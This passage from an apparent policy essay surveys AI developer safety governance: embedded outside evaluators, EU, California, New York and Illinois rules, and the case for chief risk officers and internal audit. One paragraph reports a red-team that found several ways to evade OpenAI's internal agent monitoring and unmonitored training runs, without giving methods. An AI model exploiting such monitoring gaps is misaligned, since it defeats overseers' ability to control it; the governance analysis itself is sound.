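The delay also set Anthropic back fairly little. Smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay therefore reveals little about what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its place to a rival. A harder test would come in January if the safeguards were not ready and Amodei wanted to start anyway, because the officer's duty to approve development decisions would then matter.

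### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

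METR has used this freedom to disagree in public. In October it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the company's models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer are jointly responsible for approving such reports.

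Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways to evade it, and found that when the testing began, nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It might have done so without the review, but outsiders can compare the system before and after, a comparison that researchers studying privacy offices could seldom make.

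The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because evaluators lack examiners' legal powers and work by agreement with the companies. The companies also still control some of the evidence. In November METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

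Anthropic's own policy may soon require it to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of a risk report. The requirement applies when the report covers models that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met the threshold for such acceleration. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This can embarrass the company, but reviewers have no power to stop a release.

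### What the law asks of internal roles

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to describing a chief risk officer. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The safety chapter asks signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
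- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and this person may not also run research or product development.
- Somebody such as a head of internal audit checks the whole system and reports to the overseers.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. But the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A responsible scaling officer who was also chief science officer would struggle to meet the code's rule on separation.

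OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its plan under the code. The part on responsibility puts the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in charge of oversight for European purposes and makes two OpenAI companies answerable under the law. It names no executive for the monitoring role, although the full version may.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, including the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. The law lets each company decide which posts to create. Its whistleblower protections matter more to safety staff. A developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for managing critical safety risks who reports a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Private evaluators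 such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who took the same concern to one first would not clearly be protected.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025, before amendments, also required developers to name senior people responsible for compliance.

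Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks on developers. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could ask who approved each release and whether anybody objected. But an audit against a company's own framework will find little wrong if the company promised little in it.

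None of these laws requires a developer to have an officer who can stop a release. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills that would let the government itself block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The case for a chief risk officer and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued since before most of these rules existed that AI developers should organise risk management the way banks and other large companies do. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies a common model of corporate control to them. Product and research teams form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists, under someone such as a chief risk officer, form the second line and advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether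 the first two are working and reports to the board instead of to management.

If the thermostat company adopted this model, the product manager would remain responsible for the risk that burglars could obtain the estimates of which houses are empty. The risk officer would test the manager's safeguards. The auditor would check whether the test had taken place and tell the board if the manager had ignored it.

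Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that models can have dangerous abilities nobody expected, and that a board that hears about them only from managers may get too reassuring a picture. An audit team could find weak procedures, give directors a second account, and receive reports from whistleblowers. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Most respondents supported nearly all of the 50 practices listed, which included a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and internal audit. But it is easy to agree that a company should have a risk officer, and the survey did not measure what such officers achieve.

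Schuett recognises that audits slow the company down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where few people understand both auditing and the models, and developers compete to hire those who do.

Requiring banks to add risk committees did not clearly make them safer, and AI developers could likewise adopt all three lines of defense without changing how they operate. An auditor who checks only procedures might not notice. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the review is designed to check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

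Adding an internal auditor seems better than creating another senior title. Anthropic and OpenAI already have people whose job is to assess risk, but outsiders know very little about what happens when those people object. An auditor who reported to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could count the objections and see which ones changed a release.

### How the posts compare with the seven conditions

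The developers do best on *outside pressure*. Evaluators, governments and journalists examine how the models behave, so a company can't satisfy them just by appointing someone. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most uses of its models inside and outside the company, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported.

On paper, Anthropic's officer can stop a release by withholding approval, and a board committee can stop one at OpenAI. Neither is publicly known to have refused a release that the chief executive wanted. Anthropic's officer shares decisions with the chief executive, and staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member. OpenAI's research leaders for each risk report to Jain, which puts them one step further from the board.

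Safety officers have almost no *protection from dismissal*. The European code and SB 53 forbid some kinds of retaliation, but the companies' own rules do not limit who may remove a safety officer. The short tenure of OpenAI's head of preparedness suggests that such a post can easily change hands. The *legal mandate* is also weak. The European code suggests a chief risk officer as one way to comply, and the American laws do not require one.

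OpenAI's reorganisation is a test of *staff in business units*. Experts on biological and cyber risk now work beside the engineers, which should help them hear of problems early, as it did for privacy staff. But The Next Web noted that no single team now sees all the risks, so a model whose individual risks are tolerable could still be dangerous overall. Jain would also need a small central office, like those the privacy chiefs had.

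*The officer's own incentives* are the hardest to observe. Anthropic has filed to go public, and many expect OpenAI to do the same. A safety officer who owns shares could lose a great deal of money by refusing a release shortly before a listing. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the financial motive to approve a release for a founder but not for an officer hired later. The European code asks companies to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A company could show that it has done so simply by publishing how it pays the officer and whether delaying a model reduces that pay.
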